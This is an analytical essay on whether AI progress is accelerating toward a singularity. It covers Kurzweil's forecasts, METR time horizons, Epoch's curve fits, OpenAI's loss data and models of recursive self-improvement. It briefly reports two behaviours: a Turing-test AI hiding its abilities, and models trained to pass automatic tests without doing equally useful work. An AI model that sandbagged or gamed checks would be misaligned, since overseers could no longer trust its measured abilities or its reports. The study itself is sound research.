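Neither curve has a special point at any of these dates. Multiplying the threshold by 1,000 delays the singularity by six to eight years on the first curve and by thirteen on the second. Using the higher estimate of the brain's computing power would have the same effect.

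### Allen's complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized the part of the argument about software. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To create that software, they said, researchers must understand the brain in detail, duplicate it without such understanding, or build something equivalent from scratch. In their view, understanding the brain by 2045 would require science to speed up enormously.

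Allen and Greaves argued the opposite, that the brain gets harder to understand as researchers learn more, because each closer look reveals more variation. They called this the complexity brake. In Jones's idea-production equation, it corresponds to a low φ, meaning that past discoveries make the next ones harder.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read his book, since the article cited only his 2001 essay. The book describes a "scientist's pessimism" among specialists too close to current difficulties. In 1990, biochemists had spent a year sequencing a ten-thousandth of the human genome, so finishing seemed likely to take a century. The comparison is only partly fair, because sequencing collects data and Allen was talking about understanding it.

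Kurzweil made a better argument in his 2006 reply to Kelly. The human genome contains the brain's design and compresses to only 30 to 100 million bytes, so he concluded that the design is about a billion times simpler than the finished brain. The genome's size limits the length of the instructions for growing a brain, but short instructions can produce something very hard to analyse.

In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) argued that a lack of understanding need not stop researchers, because scanners let them model and simulate a system without understanding it.

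AI developers mostly followed Allen's third option. They trained large neural networks on text and other data, without copying the brain or having a detailed theory of it. The complexity brake may be real in neuroscience, but it did not slow AI, because progress in AI did not depend on understanding the brain. This also undermines Kurzweil's argument for 2029, which assumed that reverse engineering the brain would supply the software.

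### The hardware forecasts and the record

A timeline that Computerwoche published gives Kurzweil's forecasts for 2020 and 2025, and his book adds an earlier one.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer matches the brain, at 10^16 calculations a second | By 2010 | Japan's K computer did so in 2011 |
| $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations a second | 2020, or 2023 by his formula | At most about 2 × 10^15 in 2025 |
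| Computers can simulate an entire human brain | 2025 | Not achieved |
| Computing per dollar doubles at least once a year | From 2005 | Every 16 months on average to 2023 |

The figure for 2025 comes from Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale for $999 that January. Nvidia advertised about 1.8 × 10^15 operations a second, but that figure applies only to very low-precision arithmetic under favourable conditions. At the 32-bit precision common in scientific computing, the card performs about 6 × 10^13. In 2025, the card therefore still fell short of the forecast for 2020 by a factor of between 6 and 180.

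The forecast for brain simulation was off by much more. In 2024, neuroscientists published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with some 86 billion in a human brain.

The dates slipped because, by Kurzweil's own figures, computing power per dollar grew more slowly than he predicted. In 2024 he wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, but his formula had predicted a gain of about 220,000 times by 2023. Growth should have accelerated, but it slowed from one doubling a year to one every sixteen months. In the 2024 book he describes the long-term trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which is a plain exponential. The second level of exponential growth, which resembled the accelerating milestones, has not appeared in the last two decades.

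Kurzweil's forecast for AI has held up much better than his forecast for cheap computers. By late 2026, AI systems could already outperform experts at many intellectual tasks. They run in large data centres, so the computing power that $1,000 buys was never the relevant limit. Kurzweil has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine will pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029. He expects the winning program will have to hide some of its abilities, since instant answers to hard mathematical problems would reveal that it is a machine.

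In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil kept both dates and stressed that "singularity" is a metaphor and does not imply infinite rates of change. He also wrote that the world had entered the steep part of the exponential in the early 2020s, although he had told Kelly in 2006 that an exponential looks the same everywhere. In a profile in the NZ Herald, he cited the rise in computing per dollar as the reason the singularity was only 20 years away.

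Kurzweil's threshold for the singularity has changed more than his date. In a statement quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expected people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with machines. In the 2024 book, the gain by 2045 is "many millions-fold". At a doubling every sixteen months, a thousandfold increase takes about thirteen years, but the date stayed the same.

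## Whether measured AI progress is accelerating

Kurzweil's dates depended on the price of computing power, which is an input to AI rather than a measure of what AI systems can do. Three newer measures come closer: the length of the tasks a system can complete, its combined score on many benchmarks, and how well it predicts text. The first two began to improve faster in 2024, and the third only in early 2026.

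### What the measures record

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. For each system it fits the curve

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^k]

where t is the time a task takes a person, h is the horizon and k sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when t = h. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), the example is Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This doesn't mean that the model works for almost five hours. It succeeds at about half of the tasks that take people that long, and may need much less time itself.

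The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines nearly 40 benchmarks. It uses a method from educational testing that estimates test difficulty and model ability together, so models can be placed on the same scale even if they were run on different tests. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a rise from 130 to 143 is not a 10% gain in intelligence.

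Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts unseen text. A base model is a language model before reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful answers and actions. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens (words or parts of words) that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

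Steady progress looks different on each scale. Time horizons would have a constant doubling time, and the ECI would rise in a straight line, since the forum user dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform* that a linear rise in the index corresponds to an exponential rise in time horizon. Loss should flatten, because it usually follows a power law in computing power, as *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes. If a tenfold increase in computing power cuts loss from 1.00 to 0.90, the next tenfold increase cuts it only to 0.81. A loss curve that falls in a straight line while computing power grows exponentially is therefore doing better than the scaling law.

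### Time horizons since 2025

In March 2025, METR first estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. It noted that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but only six models supported this. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new figures lay within the old margins of error. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, the update put the doubling time at about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and three months for those from 2025 alone. A doubling time of 3.5 months means roughly tenfold growth a year.

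The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis allowing for errors in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no person had completed, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. However, a consistent error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. This would leave the growth rate unchanged, but at a doubling every 3.5 months it would shift the date of any given horizon by about four months. METR may also have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

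METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

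This unevenness does not account for the acceleration. The leading models passed through the easy range between 2023 and late 2024, when a small gain in ability should have lengthened horizons a great deal. Horizons grew even faster in 2025, when each doubling was harder. Measured by difficulty, the acceleration was probably larger than the doubling times suggest.

The horizon at 80% success gives more reason for doubt. It used to grow in step with the 50% horizon, but commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the two had diverged in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had a surprisingly long 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was on the straight line through those of the earlier models o3 and GPT-5.2. Some METR staff suspected that noise had inflated the recent 50% estimates.

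The post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the fast growth to AI companies devoting more and more of their computing power to reinforcement learning, an increase that cannot continue once reinforcement learning uses a large part of the total. Even a temporary speed-up would have a lasting effect, because two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave horizons about ten times longer than two years at the old pace, or two years ahead of the old trend.

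### The case for superexponential horizons

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, relied on a stronger claim. Its forecasters gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the next three take 3.6, 3.24 and 2.9 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. This is hyperbolic growth, with a growth exponent b of about 0.15.

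The table starts both curves from a horizon of five hours.

| Months from the start | Doubling every 4 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| 6 | 14.1 hours | 14.6 hours |
| 12 | 40 hours | 52 hours |
| 20 | 160 hours | 480 hours |
| 30 | 900 hours | 46,000 hours |
| 40 | 5,100 hours | infinite |

Each doubling of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete might take less time than the last. One argument for this is that later doublings require fewer new skills. A two-day project may require planning and error correction that a one-day task does not, but someone who can manage a one-month project probably needs few new skills for a two-month one. Another argument is that useful AI systems speed up AI research, which shortens the later doublings.

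A third argument comes from the definition of the time horizon. People can complete very long projects, given enough time, because they notice and correct their own mistakes. An AI system that did this as well as people might succeed at more than half of tasks of any length, which would make its time horizon infinite even though its ability was finite and perhaps no more than human. A time horizon that grows at a fixed exponential rate never becomes infinite, so human-level AI by this standard requires superexponential growth at some stage. But the infinity results from the unit of measurement, and a steadily improving system could reach it.

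Nguyen and Fithian's results count somewhat against the argument from skills. They found that for tasks that take humans more than 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of that time adds about the same amount of difficulty. Their tasks are too short to settle whether this also holds for projects that take months.

### Running out of long tasks

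METR also needs longer tasks to keep measuring horizons. In a February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) noted that most of the tasks in its original calculation took people eight hours or less. Once a system succeeds at nearly all of these, its horizon depends on extrapolating the fitted curve past the longest tasks.

A small change in the results can then greatly change the horizon. Suppose k = 0.87, which makes the 80% horizon about a fifth of the 50% horizon. If a test has 20 tasks that each take eight hours, a system that succeeds at 17 of them (85%) has a 50% horizon of 59 hours, and one that succeeds at 18 (90%) has a 50% horizon of 100 hours.

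Timing two people on each of fifty new 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of specialist work. If horizons double every 3.5 months, those tasks may become too easy for the best systems within a year or so. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR had concluded, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. They ran diagnostic checks on the time-horizon estimates and added a second measure, the METR Capability Index (MCI).

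Automatic scoring can also distort the measured trend. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass a popular coding benchmark's tests. If that fraction stayed constant, correcting for it would lower the measured level of ability but not its growth rate. But if developers increasingly train their models to pass automatic tests, scores could accelerate without an equal acceleration in useful work.

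### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Both figures assume that progress follows a straight line with one bend. Epoch AI's later *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined whether another curve predicts the data better, including one that reaches infinity at a finite date.

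Epoch used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and scores on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, with y as the score and t as time.

| Curve | Equation | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + b·t | Steady |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Steady, after a jump and a change of pace |
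| Bent line | A line with at most one bend, placed by the data | Steady after the bend |
| Log-augmented line | a + t·(b + c·ln t) | Accelerates slowly |
| Quadratic | a + b·t + c·t² | Accelerates |
| Power law | a + b·(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Accelerates |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Accelerates at a constant percentage rate |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at t₀ |

Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024, write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means that the horizon is growing exponentially, and an exponential curve means that it is growing double-exponentially.

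Epoch tested all the curves on data not used to fit them, to avoid favouring those with more constants. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, measured the curve's errors in predicting later models, then added one observation and repeated the process. The first cutoffs ranged from January 2024 for time horizons to January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch chose in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff.

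Epoch also prepared each dataset in four ways. One kept only the models that set a new record, and another kept the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records to daily values, partly because a company that releases models more often can otherwise appear to progress faster. Epoch also removed single observations, or a tenth of the daily data at a time, to test whether a different curve would then fit best. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

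Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration rather than a single linear trend from 2023 onward. Across those three, separate trends for reasoning models and other models performed best, with reasoning models starting at a higher level and improving two to three times as fast. But for any one measure, several other accelerating curves did about as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

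Scores on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line fit them best. Models taking the test get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions unlike those in which companies have recently trained them. But the data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models appeared, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

The three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. Both suit reinforcement learning because computers can easily check the answers, and AI companies have focused on these subjects. Epoch warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

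The success of the reasoning split is evidence for a jump followed by a new steady pace, like the growth modes Hanson saw in economic history. But the split had an advantage over the other curves, because Epoch used labels identifying the reasoning models to fit it and only dates and scores to fit the others. Epoch acknowledged that the label is imprecise. Within the same few months, companies also expanded reinforcement learning and let models use far more computing power for each answer.

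Epoch's test cannot exclude a singularity either. Six months is long enough to show that a straight line rises too slowly, but too short to distinguish most accelerating curves from one another. In the table of horizons above, the exponential and the hyperbola differ by 3% after six months, far less than the uncertainty in any model's horizon. Epoch's eight curves also did not include that hyperbola. On Epoch's logarithmic scale it becomes a − c·ln(t₀ − t), which rises much less abruptly near t₀ than the hyperbola Epoch tested.

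Breaking the record down by company also weakens the case for continuous acceleration. In a late 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger observed that the 2024 break in the ECI reflected a speedup at OpenAI. Anthropic's models kept to their old trend until late 2025, then also began improving about twice as fast. Because Anthropic was the leading company by then, the overall record seemed to speed up twice, although each company had sped up only once.

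In spring 2026, the essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* drew a cautious conclusion about whether progress at Anthropic was accelerating, because the main evidence was a single model, Mythos, whose strength might have come from an unusually large increase in training computation. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, though the cause is disputed (discussed in Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*).

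Dprkay notes that a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, would still be superexponential growth overall, and also suspects that the ECI tends to produce straight lines because benchmark designers respond to each generation of models by writing harder tests.

### A hyperbola that measured attention

A hyperbola can also fit a measure that has little to do with ability. Pedersen's *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026) is deliberately absurd and includes a countdown clock, but its method is more careful than that of many serious forecasts. Pedersen fitted hyperbolas to five series: scores on a general-knowledge benchmark, tokens per dollar, the time between major model releases, the share of code written by an AI assistant, and the number of research papers about "emergent" AI behaviour.

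Pedersen used a series to estimate the singularity date only if one date gave a better hyperbolic fit than earlier or later dates. For four of the series, the fit kept improving as the date moved further into the future, where a hyperbola becomes indistinguishable from a straight line. Only the count of papers had a best-fitting date, which was in 2034. A reader found three wrong benchmark scores, but correcting them did not change the date because the benchmark had no influence on it.

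Pedersen concluded that machines were improving at a constant rate while people's excitement about them accelerated. The claim about excitement is reasonable, but the claim about constant improvement does not follow. Benchmark scores cannot rise above 100%, so they must level off however fast the models improve. Pedersen also took the logarithm of tokens per dollar, so a straight line in that series means exponential growth. The series on AI-written code had only two points, which any of the hyperbolas could fit perfectly.

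### The break in OpenAI's loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed loss as a shared measure of progress, partly because it does not rely on a set of test questions that can become too easy for models. He published the loss of 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen in training.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out an unreleased OpenAI model for which Pachocki also gave a figure. Other fits put the later rate at between four and ten times the earlier one, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och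 kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it. On the fitted line, loss fell by about 0.12 between February and mid-November 2026, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier pace. The scaling law instead predicts smaller and smaller falls unless computing power or training methods improve much faster than before.

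*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several doubts about the data. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its figures may not correct for this. Suppose a piece of code has 1,000 tokens and a loss of 0.50 per token. If a new tokenizer divides the same code into 900 longer tokens, an equally good model has a loss of about 0.56 per token. That increase would cancel more than two years of progress at the earlier rate. An uncorrected change could make progress before 2026 look slower than it was, but it would not explain the steep fall in loss afterwards.

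The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely but possible, and noted that OpenAI had admitted the sample of unseen code was small.

Even if the break is real, it does not give a singularity date. Two straight lines describe one change of pace, and loss cannot fall below zero. In practice it has a higher floor, because some of what programmers write is unpredictable. Converting loss into equivalent computing power can still turn a straight line into a hyperbola. Suppose that loss above the floor is proportional to C^(−α), where C is computing power and α is a positive constant. If loss falls in a straight line and would reach the floor at time T, the computing power needed to match it under the original law grows as

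C ∝ 1 / (T − t)^(1/α)

This is hyperbolic growth with b = α, and C becomes infinite at T. The conversion is correct, but T depends on an unknown floor and on a line fitted to less than a year of data.

### A delayed scale-up

A less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI's pretraining had fallen behind and then caught up. The forum user gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that METR should have treated this as the default hypothesis. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem with a model code-named Spud. Spud appeared in about March 2026, close to the bend in METR's plot. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI also had computing power it had not yet been able to use for larger training runs, so further gains could follow within months.

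The earlier models support this account. As Mowshowitz points out, loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, even though GPT-5.2 was far more capable. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5 in 2026. Part of the steep fall therefore returned OpenAI to a loss it had already reached with a bigger model.

If the delay only moved progress from one period to another, the average over both is a better guide to the underlying pace. On METR's two lines, loss fell by about 0.19 in the four years to November 2026, or a little under 0.05 a year, which is about twice the pace before the break and a third of the pace since. If the catch-up account is right, the fall will slow once OpenAI has used up its accumulated research and computing power. A continued fall at 0.156 a year through 2027 would be hard to explain that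 way.

Anthropic's pretraining did not stall in the same way, so its record offers a partial check. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. METR's researchers judged that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. They thought part of the difference might be due to OpenAI's flat years, since Anthropic's loss had kept falling throughout. The two companies used different data, so the slopes are not directly comparable. The delayed scale-up probably accounts for much of the sevenfold figure, but a speed-up at Anthropic would need another explanation.

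### Why loss and capability scores disagree

The ECI and METR's own index show no break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. On 5 December, Kinniment, Shetty and their colleague Brian Goodrich proposed a reason in a short METR note, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well their base model predicts text and in how much they gain from producing more output, for example by reasoning at length before they answer. Models can use as much output as they need on both indices, so both abilities raise their scores, but only the base model's text prediction affects loss.

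OpenAI's recent history fits this explanation. Its base models hardly improved from 2023 to 2025, but OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train them to reason. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149. That gap is slightly larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning also greatly raised capability at Anthropic with almost no change in loss.

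Suppose, for example, that a capability score rises by 15 points a year. Before 2026, better reasoning contributes 12 of those points and pretraining contributes 3. Afterwards, reasoning contributes 3 and pretraining contributes 12. The sharp break in loss would then reflect a change in the source of progress, while the score would keep rising at the same rate.

METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than its full reports. Researchers could test it by measuring how much each model gains from extra output and checking whether those gains slowed when pretraining sped up. Until someone does this, it also remains possible that capability accelerated in 2026 but the benchmarks were too easy to show it. This is a serious possibility because sufficiently hard tests are difficult to write.

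### Discoveries as a measure

New discoveries can measure progress even when benchmarks are exhausted, because they solve problems nobody has solved before. In August 2026, METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush published *How much has discovery accelerated?*, for which they gathered all the public records they could find of discoveries over time and looked for changes in slope. They found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software security vulnerabilities. Mathematical results had accelerated somewhat, though these are harder to count objectively. Improvements to algorithms and other optimisations had not accelerated dramatically.

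If AI had sped up research in general, optimisation should have benefited too, since computers can check a faster program as easily as a working security exploit. But the number of discoveries depends on more than a model's ability. Software contains many undiscovered flaws, and once a model is good enough to find them, people can run thousands of copies at once. Discoveries then surge even if the model's ability has improved steadily, and may decline again when the easier flaws run out. Heavily optimised algorithms may have little room left for improvement.

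Cunningham and Rush called their observations very loose and used only public discoveries, so they could have missed advances that AI companies kept private. Their result for mathematics was also soon out of date. According to Techkoll, OpenAI announced in early December that an AI model had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a famous open problem. Counting such a result the same as a minor lemma would understate the change, but counting only famous problems would leave too few data points to fit a curve.

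## Whether AI research can keep speeding itself up

If AI systems are improving faster because they help to build their successors, the acceleration could feed on itself. Good described this loop in words in 1965. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff put it into equations in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985), and called the resulting singularity date the "infinity point". In his model, a research community of effective size C, which includes machines, raises x, the computing power that a dollar buys. Each year the community spends a fixed sum on more machines that do research. With constants A and B,

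growth rate of x = A·C and dC/dt = B·x

Once machines make up most of the community, x is proportional to C², and C grows at the rate A·C/2. This is hyperbolic growth with b = 1, so the time left before C becomes infinite is 2/(A·C), or two divided by the growth rate of x. If computing power per dollar is growing by 35% a year at that stage, this is less than six years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would stop being valid, and did not expect anything to become infinite.

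Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, described the same loop in *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), using machine researchers that double their speed every two years of their own working time. Each doubling takes half as many calendar years as the last, so the total time T is

T = 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …

Halving every term gives the same series without its first term, so T/2 = T − 2, and T is four years.

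Both arguments are based on the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If later doublings take more, AI research might still keep speeding itself up or it might slow down, depending on how quickly the work increases.

### Returns to research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examine whether AI research could keep speeding itself up once AI systems can do all of it. They assume a fixed supply of chips, so all progress comes from better software, such as more efficient training methods. The outcome depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

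Suppose a doubling of efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers are working on it, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. If r is above 1, this ratio is below 1 and each doubling is faster than the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

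| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain | Infinite efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.5 months | 20 months | after 20.5 months |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | 38 months | after 55 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years | never |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 12 months | 12 years | never |

With r = 1.2, software grows hyperbolically, though it accelerates gently at first. With r = 0.8, software keeps improving but more and more slowly, even though machines do all the research. Yudkowsky's series is the extreme case in which r is infinite and each doubling takes half as long as the last.

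In the idea-production equation, r corresponds to λ/(1−φ), which is only about 0.32 in Bloom and colleagues' data for the US economy. A software explosion therefore requires returns to research to be at least three times as high in AI software as in the economy as a whole.

Eth and Davidson compare the growth of software efficiency, in several areas of machine learning and computer science, with the growth in the number of researchers. They call the ratio of the two growth rates r. If efficiency doubles every nine months and the number of researchers doubles every twelve, for example, r is 1.33. They conclude that r is probably above 1, which would mean that AI research can keep speeding itself up. In a later paper, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If r is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency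 takes almost three times as long as the last, and if r is 3.6, about 0.6 times as long. They put the probability at about 60% that full automation would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and at about 20% that it would produce more than ten.

### Experiments and training runs

Computing power for experiments has grown every year along with the number of researchers, and some of the progress credited to the researchers may have come from that computing power. Suppose the number of researchers doubles every year, computing power for experiments quadruples, and the two matter equally. Total research input then grows 2.8-fold a year instead of twofold, and the r of 1.33 in the example falls to 0.89.

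Fixed hardware makes the problem worse. AI researchers multiply as software improves, but if the number of experiments stays the same, the extra researchers add only half as much to the growth of research input. In the example, the strength of the loop drops to 0.44, less than half the threshold of 1 for an explosion. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically also reduced the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. If that requirement falls as fast as the computing power needed to run each AI researcher, the strength returns to 0.89. Small changes in these assumptions can move the estimate from one side of 1 to the other, and the historical data cannot settle them because researchers and computing power grew together.

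Training time is a second obstacle. If training a new model takes three months, doubling times cannot keep shrinking to weeks and then days. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training instead of building a more capable model. That would remove the fixed delay, but each generation would improve by less. They expect both obstacles to slow progress but not necessarily prevent an explosion.

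### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI does not yet do all of AI research, but it may already do enough to speed it up. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, investigating this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

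Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equal to two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

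Anthropic could redact anything not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help competitors. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The public therefore has METR's judgement and one main measurement, the AECI, which is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

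Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that an earlier estimate without the newest internal models was about 1.7. From public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old rate.

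When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considered that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The figure would also be lower if other companies had sped up before October 2025, as OpenAI apparently did.

Given all this, METR said it would not be surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. It also limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, since the AECI provides little information about vaguer work.

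Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that the report of rapid progress came about two weeks before Anthropic's planned stock market listing. A company selling shares has reason to welcome such a report. But in August, Anthropic had publicly given a lower figure than METR did, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to exaggerate.

### AI assistance or a late change in training

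METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. A faster pace is evidence of a feedback loop only if AI is helping to cause it.

nostalgebraist, who observed that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up only once, proposed a simpler cause. OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 came with large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit later. Nobody credited OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, which were too weak at the time, so it seems odd to credit them with Anthropic's. If reasoning training had doubled the pace and AI assistance had then doubled it again, the leading models should by now be improving four times as fast as originally, but they are not.

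METR published little evidence for crediting AI with the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. This does not rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, because a company can expand reinforcement learning by taking computing power from other kinds of training. METR saw internal figures for each kind of training and could have checked whether this happened, but outsiders cannot. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

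METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". AI could still have a large effect on the pace of research, since it can speed up people without replacing them.

The two explanations may apply to different months. METR thought that other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and its 80% figure refers to the acceleration in October 2026. Late reasoning training could have started the faster pace, and AI assistance could have sustained it after the first gains ran out. A single year of faster growth is consistent with either explanation, but they predict different results later. If nostalgebraist is right about the whole period, Anthropic's pace should level off or fall as reinforcement learning reaches the limits of the available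 computing power, whereas it should keep rising as the models improve if AI is the main cause.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions for meeting it. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The second is that the increase plausibly comes from AI automating research, not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

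A threshold of this kind is a growth rate, like Nordhaus's 20%, but it applies to one company, which could cross it long before the world economy changes. Applying it also requires judging what would have happened without AI. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, the pace due to AI alone is about 1.7 or 1.8 times the old one, depending on how one divides the credit. Whether that meets a threshold of two depends on how strictly one reads the second condition.

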